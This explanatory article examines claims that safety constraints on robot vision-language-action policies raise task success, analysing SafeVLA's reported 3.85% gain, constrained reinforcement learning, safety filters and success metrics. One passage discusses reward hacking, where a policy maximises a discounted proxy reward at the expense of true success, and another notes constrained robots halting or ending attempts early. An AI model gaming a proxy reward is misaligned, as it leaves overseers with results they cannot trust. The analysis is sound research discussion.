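# Claims that adding safety constraints raises robot task success

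## Robot policies, safety costs and success rates

A safety constraint on a robot is a limit on forbidden events, such as collisions. Several studies published since 2025 report that robots under a safety constraint collided less and also completed more of their tasks. Engineers usually expect such a constraint to reduce performance, because a robot that must avoid collisions has fewer ways to do its job. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported the best-known figures, an 83.58% lower cost of safety violations and a 3.85% higher success rate than a robot trained for the task alone.

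The usual expectation that safety constraints reduce performance has a basis in how training works. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that when a single network learns both to earn reward and to avoid harm, the updates that increase reward can conflict with those that reduce harm. Too little weight on safety permits violations, and too much makes the robot overcautious. Their own system, a simulated humanoid that walks while avoiding a protected region, reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the return it earned without the safety layer. The introduction to *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of robot arms working among obstacles, describes task progress and collision avoidance as inherently conflicting, but in the study's experiments the constrained policy had the highest average success rate of all the methods compared.

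### How a robot policy learns

Suppose a household robot with a wheeled base, one arm and a gripper is told to fetch a mug. Its policy is the rule that chooses its next action. Here the policy is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), developers commonly build a VLA by extending a network already trained on images and text so that it outputs low-level actions. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the robot has two cameras, one facing the direction of travel and one watching the arm. It chooses among 20 actions, which include moving the base by 20 cm, turning it by 6 or 30 degrees, shifting the arm by 2 or 10 cm, and picking something up.

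An episode is one attempt at one task. In the mug task, the episode begins with the robot somewhere in a house it has never seen and ends when the robot finishes, gives up or runs out of time. Zhang and colleagues allow 600 steps and count anything longer as a failure. They test each kind of task in roughly 170 to 200 houses and report averages.

Most of these policies start with imitation learning. Developers record an expert doing the task, then train the network to predict the expert's action from what the robot's cameras showed at that moment. SPOC, the policy Zhang and colleagues started from, learned from millions of frames of expert behavior in computer-generated houses. This kind of training does not measure harm. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that the policies they tested are trained to minimize errors in the action or the end point, with no penalty for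 contact force or for moving nearby objects.

Reinforcement learning lets the robot practice. The robot attempts the task and receives a reward, for instance 1 for delivering the mug and 0 otherwise, and training then makes the actions behind the better attempts more likely. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is practice of this kind that starts from an already trained policy, the base policy. One recipe, which *SafeDojo* uses, has the policy make 16 attempts from the same starting point and grades each attempt i against the others:

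A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If 4 of the 16 attempts deliver the mug, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets a grade of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training shifts the network toward the successes. A policy trained in a similar way on task reward alone is a natural baseline for evaluating a safety method. Zhang and colleagues use FLaRe as that baseline.

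### A budget for violations

A violation is an event that the safety rules forbid, most often a collision. To train against violations, researchers give the robot a second score, the cost, alongside its reward. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, each step on which the robot bumps into something in a narrow corner or touches dangerous equipment, such as an active stovetop, adds a cost of 1. Violations that unfold over several steps, such as hitting an obstacle that has just left the camera's view or knocking over fragile things beside the mug, add 1 at their final step. The cumulative cost is the total for an episode, averaged over episodes. It doesn't account for severity, so a robot wedged in a corner that collides on 30 steps in a row adds 30, while one that breaks a glass may add 1.

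The standard mathematical frame for learning with such costs is the constrained Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states of the robot and its surroundings, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward, and one or more costs with a limit on each. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ b

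Here r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and E is the average over episodes. The discount factor γ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.99, gives later steps slightly less weight. The cost budget b is the highest average cost the policy may incur.

The budget applies to an average, so it guarantees nothing about a single episode, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses. With a budget of 2 (ignoring the discount), a robot that completes nine episodes without a violation and then collides 20 times in the tenth is exactly at its limit. Budgets from different studies are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 20% of the 11.5982 cost at which FLaRe settled, or about 2.32 violations per episode. The budget in *SafeDojo* is 0.2, but it limits a predicted probability of contact, averaged over the 16 riskiest steps of an attempt.

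Reinforcement learning needs one quantity to improve, and the Lagrangian form supplies it by folding the constraint into the objective:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of  J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b)

The new symbol λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost during training. It works like a price for violations, in units of reward. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price by the rule

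λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − b))

where α is a step size. The price rises while the robot exceeds its budget and falls otherwise. It stops at zero because a negative price would reward collisions.

Zhang and colleagues start λ at 0.001 and use α = 0.035. Suppose the household robot begins with 11.60 violations per episode against a limit of 2.32. The excess is 9.28, so λ rises by 0.035 × 9.28 = 0.325, to 0.326. A collision that used to cancel almost no reward now cancels about a third of a unit. If violations later drop to 1.5 per episode, λ changes by 0.035 × (1.5 − 2.32) = −0.029 and falls to 0.297. In Zhang and colleagues' training on finding objects, the safety cost usually fell below the limit within about 1 million of 15 million steps and stayed there.

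Constrained fine-tuning applies this procedure to a base policy. A simpler method keeps λ fixed and subtracts that multiple of the cost from the reward, but the developer has to guess the right value. An adaptive multiplier removes the guess, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists three difficulties with it: oscillation, sensitivity to training settings, and a steady pull toward conservative behavior that is especially damaging in long tasks.

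### Filtering actions while the robot runs

A safety filter works without any retraining. The policy proposes an action, and the filter passes it on if it is safe and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe one. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, attached such a filter to a VLA that controls a robot arm. Their software encloses the gripper in one ellipsoid and the most critical obstacle in another, and computes the distance h between the two. At every step it solves

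minimize ‖u − u_VLA‖²  subject to  dh/dt ≥ −10h

where u_VLA is the motion that the policy proposes and u is the motion that the robot carries out. The constraint limits how fast the gap may close, and the limit tightens as the gap shrinks.

Suppose the household robot's gripper is 1 cm from a vase and the policy's proposed action would move it closer at 20 cm per second. The rule allows 10 × 1 = 10 cm per second, so the filter halves the approach speed and leaves any sideways motion alone. At a distance of zero, the permitted approach speed is also zero, so the gripper cannot cross the boundary. A function such as h is called a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) treats safety as never leaving a safe set, which here is the set of positions outside the obstacle. Hu and colleagues' proof for their filter assumes that the cameras locate the obstacle correctly and that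 each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents.

A filter checks every action, whereas a cost budget allows some violations as long as the average stays low. However, the nearest safe action may not bring the robot closer to completing its task. If a vase stands between the gripper and the mug it is reaching for, repeated small corrections may hold the gripper safely at the vase's edge without ever moving it around the vase. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a preferred route to the filter's calculation. Constrained fine-tuning can teach the policy a different path, but only if the policy finds one during training.

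### Success with and without violations

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task, with or without a violation. The safe success rate is the share in which it completes the task without a violation. *SafeStage* (2026) sets S_i to 1 if episode i succeeds and V_i to 1 if it contains a violation, so the success rate is the average of S_i and the safe success rate is the average of S_i(1 − V_i). The difference between the two rates is the share of episodes that succeed with a violation.

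Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, measured all four combinations for several policies in simulated tasks with built-in hazards, such as hot surfaces and narrow clearances. Their results for OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest of the four policies for which they give full figures, were:

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 42% | 6% |
| Task not completed | 37% | 15% |

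The success rate here is 48% and the safe success rate is 42%. If a safety method made every unsafe success safe, the safe success rate would rise by 6 percentage points and the success rate would not change. If it instead made the robot stop whenever a collision threatened, and the episodes that had been unsafe successes became failures, the success rate would drop to 42% and the safe success rate would not change. A higher safe success rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the robot completes more tasks.

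The gap can be much wider. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the most successful of the policies that Fan and colleagues tested in simulated kitchens, completed 81.9% of its episodes. In 37.7% of all episodes it succeeded but committed a violation, so its safe success rate was 44.2%. Violations include contact forces above 200 newtons and bystander objects pushed by more than 5 mm. Stricter or looser thresholds would change the safe success rate but not the success rate.

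Papers also define "success rate" differently. Hu and colleagues count a task as complete even if the arm hit something on the way. Tayal and Nambi count only episodes that reach the goal with zero violations, which is the safe success rate. Violation counts can also mislead on their own. *SafeStage* warns that a policy may have few violations because it rarely acts.

### Three claims about success

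Discussions of these results often conflate three claims that require different evidence: that the success rate did not fall, that it rose, and that the constraint caused the rise.

Suppose the mug-fetching robot completes 60 of 100 tasks under ordinary fine-tuning and 61 of 100 under constrained fine-tuning. For many practical purposes, it is enough that the robot became safer with no visible drop in success. Even this claim requires enough episodes to rule out a drop that would matter. One hundred per policy is a small sample, since a robot whose true success rate is 60% will quite often complete 55 or 65.

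A study shows that success rose only if the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. The unit also needs to be clear, because a rise from 60% to 63% is 3 percentage points but 5% in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract of "maintaining task success rate (+3.85%)", which could equally mean that success did not fall or that it improved.

Some researchers make the stronger, causal claim outright. Hu and colleagues conclude that "safety is a prerequisite for success in cluttered environments", reasoning that an arm that knocks over an obstacle may bury the object it was sent to pick up. Testing this requires two robots that differ only in the constraint. A filter comes close, because researchers can switch it on and off without changing the policy. Constrained fine-tuning is harder to judge, because a policy trained for another 15 million steps under a constraint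 differs from its base policy in the extra training as well as the constraint. The informative comparison is with a policy that had the same extra training, in the same scenes, with the safety cost switched off.

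## How a constraint can raise success in principle

A two-line proof shows why it is surprising that a safety constraint could help a robot complete more tasks. Let Π be the set of policies that a given network can represent, and let Π_C be the subset of those policies that stay within the cost budget. Let J be the objective, π* the best policy in Π, and π_C the best policy in Π_C.

1. Every policy in Π_C is also in Π, so π_C is in Π.
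2. No policy in Π beats π*, so J(π_C) ≤ J(π*).

In Zhang and colleagues' training problem, J is the ordinary task return. If training always found the policy with the highest success rate, their constrained robot could at best have tied with an unconstrained one. The two would tie if the best policy already stayed within the budget. In that case, the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum can be zero, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). A positive multiplier means that the budget is binding, so loosening it would usually allow more reward.

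The proof compares policies from the same set, on the same objective and in the same scenes. It does not cover a safety filter that gives the robot information its network lacks, such as the filter of Hu, Liu and colleagues, which uses a depth sensor and a second model that picks out the obstacle. Constrained fine-tuning keeps the same network and cameras, so a real gain in success means that the unconstrained policy was not the most successful one available. Training may have stopped at a poor policy, the reward may differ from success, or the policy may do badly in new scenes.

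### Training that stops at a poor policy

Reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps and can end far from the best one. In *FLaRe*, Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) compared several training methods that all received the same reward, given only for completing the task. Their method, also called FLaRe, reached 66.9% success on fetching objects in simulated houses. Two other methods for fine-tuning a pretrained policy reached 0% and 2.9%, with twice as many training steps. Removing any one of FLaRe's four stabilizing choices, such as its small learning rate, reduced its success to zero.

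Even well-trained policies leave room for improvement. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm work around a human hand holding an unfamiliar object. A conventional motion planner completed 87.0% of the episodes without a single collision. The VLA π0.5, trained on 500 collision-free demonstrations per task, completed 51.3% and collided in 10.0%. Part of the gap arose because the planner had information about the scene that π0.5 lacked, but the planner's result shows that much safer and more successful movement was physically possible.

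A constraint might lead training to a better policy, for instance because collision costs give feedback long before the task ends, but it might also lead to a worse one. A poor baseline policy shows that there is room for improvement, not that a constraint will bring it about.

### A reward that differs from success

Hu, Hendrix and colleagues equate a policy's expected return with its success rate. That is exact if every success earns 1 regardless of when it comes. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues use, a success after T steps is worth only about 0.99^T at the start of the episode. Suppose the mug-fetching robot can take either of two routes:

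| Route | Success rate | Steps | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cluttered | 80% | 50 | 0.80 × 0.99^50 ≈ 0.48 |
| Long and clear | 90% | 100 | 0.90 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.33 |

Training on reward favors the short route, so the robot completes 80% of its tasks. Even if the long route always succeeded, its discounted reward would be only 0.37. At this discount, raising success from 80% to 90% justifies a detour of at most 11 steps.

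If a collision limit is strict enough to rule out the cluttered route, the robot takes the long route and its success rate rises from 80% to 90%. Its discounted reward falls from 0.48 to 0.33, so the proof still holds for the objective that training maximized.

A looser limit gives a smaller gain. Suppose the short route causes 4 collisions per episode on average, the long route causes none, and the limit is an average of 2. The policy with the most reward within that limit takes each route half the time, which gives 85% success.

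Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this conflict for any task that pays 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise. Their own application is shortening the reasoning of language models. For a policy with success probability p whose successful attempts take L steps on average, they show that

discounted value ≈ p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

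As γ approaches 1, the second factor approaches 1, so the best policy is the one most likely to succeed, and length matters only between policies with equal success probability. If γ is too low, training can favor "a shorter yet less successful policy". In the two-route example, the long route scores higher only when γ exceeds about 0.9976.

The approximation has an error of at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the maximum number of steps and γ is the discount factor. Zhang and colleagues use 600 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a bound of about 18, but the value being approximated never exceeds 1. The approximation therefore does not guarantee that their reward ranks policies by success.

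*Delayed Geometric Discounts* (2022) shows the same effect in a simulated corridor of 2,000 positions. Reaching one end gives a reward of 1 and counts as success. Reaching the other end gives 0.9, and a stretch in the middle carries a penalty. With a low discount factor, the policy heads for the nearer end and succeeds from about half of the starting positions. Above a critical discount factor, it can reach the end with the higher reward.

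When a policy earns more reward but does worse at the real goal, researchers speak of reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes it as training on a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward, that leaves the policy with less true reward than a reference policy. Here the proxy is discounted reward and the true goal is success. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a restriction on the policy can help. Its method maximizes

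J_proxy(π) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where μ_π describes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, χ² measures how far this differs from the base policy, and λ here is a fixed weight. This objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. However, the restriction is to stay close to the base policy. A limit on collisions comes with no such guarantee, and it helps only where the safer behavior is also the more successful one. If the clear route succeeded 70% of the time, the same limit would lower success from 80% to 70%.

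The developer could also correct the reward directly. Raising the discount factor to 0.998 would make the long route the better choice without any safety constraint. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, instead limits the probability of failure and minimizes travel cost among the policies that meet that limit. A 10% limit would select the long route, while a 20% limit would permit the short one.

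It is less clear how much success robots lose in practice because their reward favors speed. When Hu, Hendrix and colleagues added a penalty of 0.01 per step, the average fetching episode shortened from 258 to 223 steps and success fell from 66.9% to 65.7%. The drop in success fits the argument, but at 1.2 percentage points it could easily be chance.

### A policy that does badly in new scenes

The best policy for the training houses may rely on habits that fail in the unseen test houses, such as passing close to door frames of a familiar width. A constraint that discourages such habits could lower success in training but raise it in testing.

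Zhang and colleagues tested their policies, without further training, in 81 types of scene unlike those in training. FLaRe succeeded 37% of the time and the constrained policy 39%, compared with 82% and 87% at finding objects in the ordinary test houses. Both policies had plenty of room to improve in the unfamiliar scenes, but the constraint's advantage was smaller there, and the two policies tied in three of the six groups of scenes.

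Rewording the instructions with synonyms widened the gap. FLaRe's success rate fell from 82% to 57%, and the constrained policy's fell from 87% to 75%. FLaRe's violations also more than tripled, to 41 per episode. The collisions may have prevented FLaRe from finishing the task, or the robot may have misunderstood its instructions, wandered for longer and hit more things.

### Collisions that ruin the task

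The most direct way for a constraint to help is to prevent collisions that would have made the task fail. Let v be the share of episodes with a violation, s₁ the success rate in those episodes and s₀ the success rate in the others. The overall success rate is

S = v·s₁ + (1 − v)·s₀

If a constraint lowers v by Δv while s₁ and s₀ stay fixed, the new success rate is (v − Δv)·s₁ + (1 − v + Δv)·s₀. Subtracting the old rate leaves

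gain = Δv·(s₀ − s₁)

The results for OpenVLA-OFT in the previous section give v = 21%, s₁ = 6/21 = 29% and s₀ = 42/79 = 53%. Removing every violation would raise the success rate by 0.21 × (53 − 29), or about 5 percentage points. Preventing every collision adds little if collisions are rare or if the robot usually recovers from them.

The difference s₀ − s₁ depends heavily on what a collision does to the robot. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings, using the same 1,839 episodes under two collision rules. Under the sliding rule, which is common in such tests, a robot that walks into a wall glides along it. Under the blocking rule, the simulator rejects the step and the robot stays where it is. Blocking lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Depending on the policy, 44–91% of the episodes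 that had succeeded with a collision under sliding failed under blocking, compared with 11–42% of those that had succeeded without one.

Blocked robots often repeated the same forward step until they ran out of time or attempts. Preventing collisions should therefore help much more under blocking than under sliding. When Pham and colleagues added a filter, success rose by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points under blocking and did not measurably change under sliding. Something similar may happen in Zhang and colleagues' houses, where 7.79 of FLaRe's 12.01 violations per episode occurred in tight corners, which can trap a robot.

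Comparing episodes with and without collisions can still give a misleading value for s₀ − s₁. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the correlation between violations and success was −0.39 for FLaRe and −0.18 for the constrained policy. A negative correlation would appear if collisions ruin tasks, but also if difficult houses cause both collisions and failures, or if a robot that cannot find its target keeps moving and has more time to collide. In the last two cases, preventing the collision would not raise the episode's chance of success to s₀.

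The error can also make collisions look less harmful than they are. *VLA-Stem* (2026) examined robot arms working near moving obstacles and found that some collision-free episodes had failed before the arm reached the later obstacle. Such episodes lower s₀.

### When avoiding a collision lowers success

A constraint changes how the robot moves, so s₁ and s₀ rarely stay fixed. With primes for the values under the constraint, the full change is

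S′ − S = (v − v′)(s₀ − s₁) + v′(s₁′ − s₁) + (1 − v′)(s₀′ − s₀)

The first term is the gain from fewer violations. The last is often negative, because an episode without a collision can still fail.

A constraint can also lower success by forcing detours. If the robot in the two-route example had a limit of 90 steps, it would never succeed by the clear route. Cui and colleagues found that robot arms which avoided collisions often halted, swung back and forth, or strayed so far from the direct path that time ran out. Others moved into positions from which they could not continue. In the test with the hand-held object, 39% of π0.5's episodes failed without a collision and 10% ended in one, so preventing every collision could have raised success by at most 10 percentage points.

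A safe movement can also put the robot in an unfamiliar position. Hu, Liu and colleagues saw their filter lift the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to the task. Across all their tasks, collision-free episodes rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. If s₁ and s₀ had stayed fixed, these increases would imply that s₀ exceeded s₁ by about 19 percentage points. On the longest tasks, however, collision-free episodes rose from 16.5% to 59.8% while success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Unless collisions had been helping, the success rate must have fallen in episodes with collisions, episodes without them, or both.

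Some tasks require contact. A robot may have to push a cup aside to reach the mug behind it, and if the rules forbid touching the cup, s₀ is zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues warn that a simple filter can also treat the target itself as an obstacle.

Tighter limits make all these losses more likely. Zhang and colleagues note that halving their budget, from 20% to 10% of FLaRe's violations, might slightly reduce success.

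### Possible sources of a reported gain

The reported success rate can rise without any change in what the robot can do, or because the robot improved for reasons unrelated to the constraint.

| Source of the reported gain | Does the robot's ability improve? | Does the constraint cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer collisions that ruin the task | Yes | Yes |
| A better training signal, including a corrected reward | Yes | Yes, though other changes to the reward might do as well |
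| Extra training or richer training scenes | Yes | No |
| A success measure that counts collisions as failures | No | It lowers collisions, which raises the score by definition |
| A weak baseline | No | No |
| Chance | No | No |

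## SafeVLA and the reported gain of 3.85%

Zhang and colleagues created SafeVLA by taking a policy that could already find and pick up objects in simulated homes and training it further under a limit on safety violations. Across three tasks, its success rate was on average 3 percentage points higher than that of FLaRe, the policy trained for the task alone. The published figure of 3.85% appears to be the same gain in relative terms.

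### How SafeVLA learned

The base policy, SPOC, has three parts. A text encoder turns the instruction into numbers, a visual encoder combines them with the images from the two cameras, and a decoder chooses the next action. The decoder uses the last 100 steps, which can help the robot keep track of an obstacle that is no longer in view. Zhang and colleagues chose SPOC partly because it had worked on real robots, with a 56% success rate.

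SafeVLA divided computer-generated houses into training and test sets at a ratio of ten to one and set three tasks. In navigation, the robot has to reach a place near a named object. In pick-up, it has to lift an object that starts within view. Fetching combines the two. The tests covered 200 houses for navigation, 171 for pick-up and 172 for fetching.

The safety rules cover five kinds of violation, which the project page of Zhang and colleagues illustrates with recordings of policies that had no safety training:

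| Kind of violation | What goes wrong | Recorded example |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | The robot gets stuck in a narrow space and keeps hitting its surroundings | It jams in an entrance hallway and collides repeatedly with furniture |
| Blind spot | The robot hits something its cameras do not show at that moment | It catches on the edge of a wall, then on a telescope |
| Fragile collection | The robot disturbs a group of breakable objects | It knocks over everything beside the spray bottle it is grasping |
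| Critical point | The robot upsets an object in an unstable position | It knocks over a mailbox on a rack and drags it along |
| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches a hazardous object | It hits a pitchfork and pushes it along, tines first |

Each rule takes one of two logical forms. The first applies to a single step:

φ(s, a) = 1 exactly when P_s(s), P_a(a) and R(s, a) all hold

Here P_s is a condition on the situation s, P_a is a condition on the action a, and R is the relation between them that creates the risk. For a corner violation, the situation might be a narrow space, the action a forward move, and the relation contact with a wall. The second form covers a whole episode and requires several events in a particular order. For a blind spot, an obstacle might come into view, disappear, and then be in the robot's path when it turns.

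Zhang and colleagues then deliberately trained the robot in scenes that provoke such violations. Their training method is the Lagrangian one described earlier, with a budget of 20% of FLaRe's violations. For each action, it estimates A_r, how much better than expected the action turned out for the task, and A_c, how many more violations than expected it led to. Leaving aside a cap on the size of each update, training then strengthens or weakens the action according to

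(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

Suppose an action brings the robot closer to the mug but scrapes a door frame, so that A_r = 0.2 and A_c = 1. At the starting λ of 0.001, the score is about +0.2, so the robot becomes more likely to repeat the action. Once λ has risen to 0.326, the score is (0.2 − 0.326) / 1.326, or about −0.1, so the robot becomes less likely to repeat it.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ rises, but it also reduces the weight on the task. At λ = 0.326, the task has 75% of the total weight and safety has 25%. The constraint can therefore raise task success only if its benefit outweighs the effect of the lower task weight.

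Training took 15 million steps each for navigation and pick-up, and 25 million for fetching. FLaRe started from the same base policy and trained for at least as many steps.

### Results on the three tasks

SafeVLA had a higher success rate than FLaRe on every task:

| Task | SafeVLA success | FLaRe success | Difference (percentage points) | Relative gain | SafeVLA violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
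| Navigation | 86.5% | 82.2% | 4.3 | 5.2% | 1.85 |
| Pick-up | 92.8% | 91.2% | 1.6 | 1.8% | 0.37 |
| Fetching | 63.7% | 60.5% | 3.2 | 5.3% | 8.98 |
| Average | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 | 3.9% | 3.74 |

The reported 83.58% reduction in violations is also an average over the tasks. On navigation, FLaRe had settled at 11.60 violations per episode during training, and SafeVLA had 1.85 in testing, which is 84% lower.

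In this study, a robot can succeed at a task no matter how many collisions it has. In one recording, a robot without safety training goes to fetch a bowl. It pushes a cooler across the floor, gets caught beside a bathtub, scatters a set of billiard balls and repeatedly drives its arm into a drawer. It then picks up the bowl, which completes the task. SafeVLA's higher success rate therefore can't result from a scoring rule that counts collisions as failures.

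The gain looks larger when expressed as a reduction in failures. FLaRe failed in 22% of episodes on average and SafeVLA in 19%, a reduction of about 14%. The reduction was 24% on navigation and 18% on pick-up, but only 8% on fetching, where both policies failed most often. SafeVLA still committed about nine violations per episode on fetching, so the small reduction might mean that harmful collisions remained. It might also mean that most fetching failures had other causes, such as a poor grasp.

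SafeVLA completed about 9 more navigation episodes than FLaRe, 3 more pick-up episodes and 5 or 6 more fetching episodes. The total difference is about 17 episodes out of 543, which is small enough that it could well be due to chance.

### The arithmetic of 3.85%

The success rates in the table allow three ways of calculating an average gain:

- The plain difference between the averages is 81.0 − 78.0 = 3.0 percentage points.
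- The average of the three relative gains is (5.2 + 1.8 + 5.3) / 3 = 4.1%.
- The relative gain in the average success rate is 0.8100 / 0.7797 − 1 = 3.9%.

The third comes closest to the published figure and matches it exactly if both averages are first rounded to two decimals (0.81 / 0.78 − 1 = 3.85%), which is probably how the figure arose.

The second decimal in 3.85% is meaningless because the gain is calculated from averages rounded to two decimals. An average that rounds to 0.81 could be between 0.805 and 0.815, and one that rounds to 0.78 could be between 0.775 and 0.785, so the relative gain could be between about 2.5% and 5.2%.

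In its comparison of visual conditions, an earlier version of the paper lists SafeVLA's success on pick-up as 91.5% instead of 92.8%. With that value, the average success rate is 80.6% and the gain over FLaRe is 2.6 percentage points, or 3.3% in relative terms. The rounded calculation still gives 3.85%, because 80.6% also rounds to 0.81.

Relative gains also make small differences look larger when success rates are low. In the 81 unfamiliar types of scene, SafeVLA leads by 39% to 37%. This is a difference of 2 percentage points but a relative gain of 5.4%, which is larger than the reported 3.85%.

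### Many fewer violations, slightly more successes

A stuck robot can add many violations in a single episode, so an 84% drop in violations doesn't mean that 84% of the episodes with collisions became safe. Zhang and colleagues report that no SafeVLA episode had more than 10 violations, and that its worst episode had 1/35 as many as FLaRe's worst. These figures probably describe only navigation, because SafeVLA averaged 8.98 violations on fetching, which would be very unlikely if no episode had exceeded 10.

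By these figures, FLaRe's worst episode may have had as many as 350 violations. Suppose one of 200 navigation episodes had 300. That episode alone would add 1.5 to the average and account for about 13% of FLaRe's violations. Preventing all 300 would turn at most one failure into a success, raising the success rate by at most half a percentage point.

A further test separates safety from success even more sharply. Zhang and colleagues gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions so that nearly every attempt would fail:

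| Policy | Success | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 9% | 2.20 |
| FLaRe | 5% | 71.68 |
| SPOC, the base policy | 6% | 14.63 |

FLaRe committed more than 32 times as many violations as SafeVLA, but the two success rates differed by only 4 percentage points. A robot that can't determine what to look for will fail the task even if it avoids the furniture. FLaRe also committed almost five times as many violations as the base policy it came from. Training for success alone apparently made the robot keep trying longer in hopeless situations or move more roughly.

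Recordings from these tests suggest one reason why a policy can become safer without succeeding more often. In an entrance hallway where a FLaRe-style policy gets stuck against the furniture, SafeVLA moves more cautiously and hits things less often, but it still fails. On the project page, Zhang and colleagues also describe SafeVLA as more likely to end an attempt when it can't make safe progress. Ending early prevents further violations but doesn't make the task more likely to succeed.

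### Other policies and changed conditions

Zhang and colleagues repeated the constrained training with four other base policies: EmbCLIP, Embodied-Codebook and a variant of each with a different visual encoder. They tested the policies on their own benchmark and on existing ones, including ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR, two sets of simulated indoor scenes without the hazards the researchers had added for SafeVLA.

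Violations fell in all eight combinations of a policy with one of those two benchmarks, by between 67% and 85%. Success rose in four combinations and fell in the other four:

| Benchmark | Changes in success for the four policies (percentage points) | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | −2.1, +5.7, +3.7, −2.0 | +1.3 |
| RoboTHOR | +2.5, −0.6, +3.9, −0.8 | +1.3 |

Each policy is compared with itself before constrained training, so even the average gain of 1.3 percentage points includes any effect of the extra practice. Constrained training reliably reduced violations but didn't reliably raise success. Zhang and colleagues describe these success rates as stable, which fits the numbers better than a claim of improvement.

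The SafeVLA paper also reports tests in houses with changed colors, lighting or materials. Changed colors reduced SafeVLA's navigation success from 86.5% to 80.4%, below FLaRe's 82.2% in the unchanged houses. With all three changes together, navigation success was 81.7%. Pick-up was less affected, with at least 90.2% success under every change. The tests compared SafeVLA only with its own results in unchanged houses, so they don't show whether it would keep its lead over FLaRe if both faced the same changes.

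On fetching, the changes in success didn't simply follow the changes in violations:

| Condition | Fetching success | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged houses | 63.7% | 8.98 |
| New colors | 60.2% | 15.34 |
| New lighting | 60.5% | 8.52 |
| New materials | 65.3% | 8.24 |
| All changes | 58.9% | 12.50 |

New colors and new lighting reduced success by similar amounts, but violations rose by 71% with new colors and fell slightly with new lighting. The new lighting presumably made objects harder to recognize or grasp without causing more collisions. This ordinary visual change lowered success by 3.2 percentage points, which equals SafeVLA's entire lead over FLaRe on fetching.

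There is even less evidence from real robots. In the earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues explained that they lacked the facilities and equipment for real-world tests. The published version adds a demonstration in which a real robot picks up an object, but gives no success rates that would allow a comparison with FLaRe. SPOC's record on real robots makes transfer from simulation plausible, but doesn't show whether a lead of 3 percentage points would remain outside simulation.

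### From outperforming to maintaining

The wording of the claim became more cautious between versions. In the conclusion of the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues wrote that SafeVLA "outperforms the state-of-the-art method in both safety and task performance". They also wrote that it performed best on every task, although later in that version they claimed only that it matched or exceeded other policies trained by reinforcement learning.

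In its later version, SafeVLA asks how to add safety constraints to a VLA "without loss of performance" and reports an effective trade-off between safety and performance. The abstract in the conference proceedings also names the measures more precisely. It replaces the 83.58% "safety improvement" with a reduction in the cumulative cost of violations, and "task performance" with the task success rate, which it now describes the method as maintaining.

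The two wordings are based on largely the same evidence. Both versions report the same success rates for SafeVLA on navigation and fetching, and the same figure of 3.85%. The current project page combines the two emphases, presenting the study as an attempt to add safety without sacrificing performance but listing +3.85% among the key results as an increase in success over FLaRe.

Zhang and colleagues observe that FLaRe's failed episodes tended to contain more violations, and they conclude that unsafe behavior often contributes to failure or coincides with it. They do not claim to have shown that avoiding collisions produced the higher success rate.

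Later researchers have mostly cited SafeVLA for its safety. Hu and colleagues, who built the safety filter for robot arms, credit training of this kind with "effectively improving safety levels" but object that it offers no firm guarantee while the robot is running. In its review of earlier work, *SafeDojo* places SafeVLA among methods that build safety into the policy itself, and criticizes them for not using a video model to predict future violations. Neither discussion mentions a gain in task success.

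Tayal and Nambi use SafeVLA as the baseline for their own method, ShieldVLA. ShieldVLA learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe, and pursues reward only when the robot can. Near unsafe situations, training focuses on recovery. Across five benchmarks, they report 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher. Both methods are designed for safety, so that gain doesn't measure the effect of adding a constraint to task-only training.

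## Blocking collisions without retraining the policy

A safety filter provides the cleanest test of whether collisions make robots fail, because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Researchers can run the policy from the same starting positions with the filter on and off, and extra training cannot explain a difference in success.

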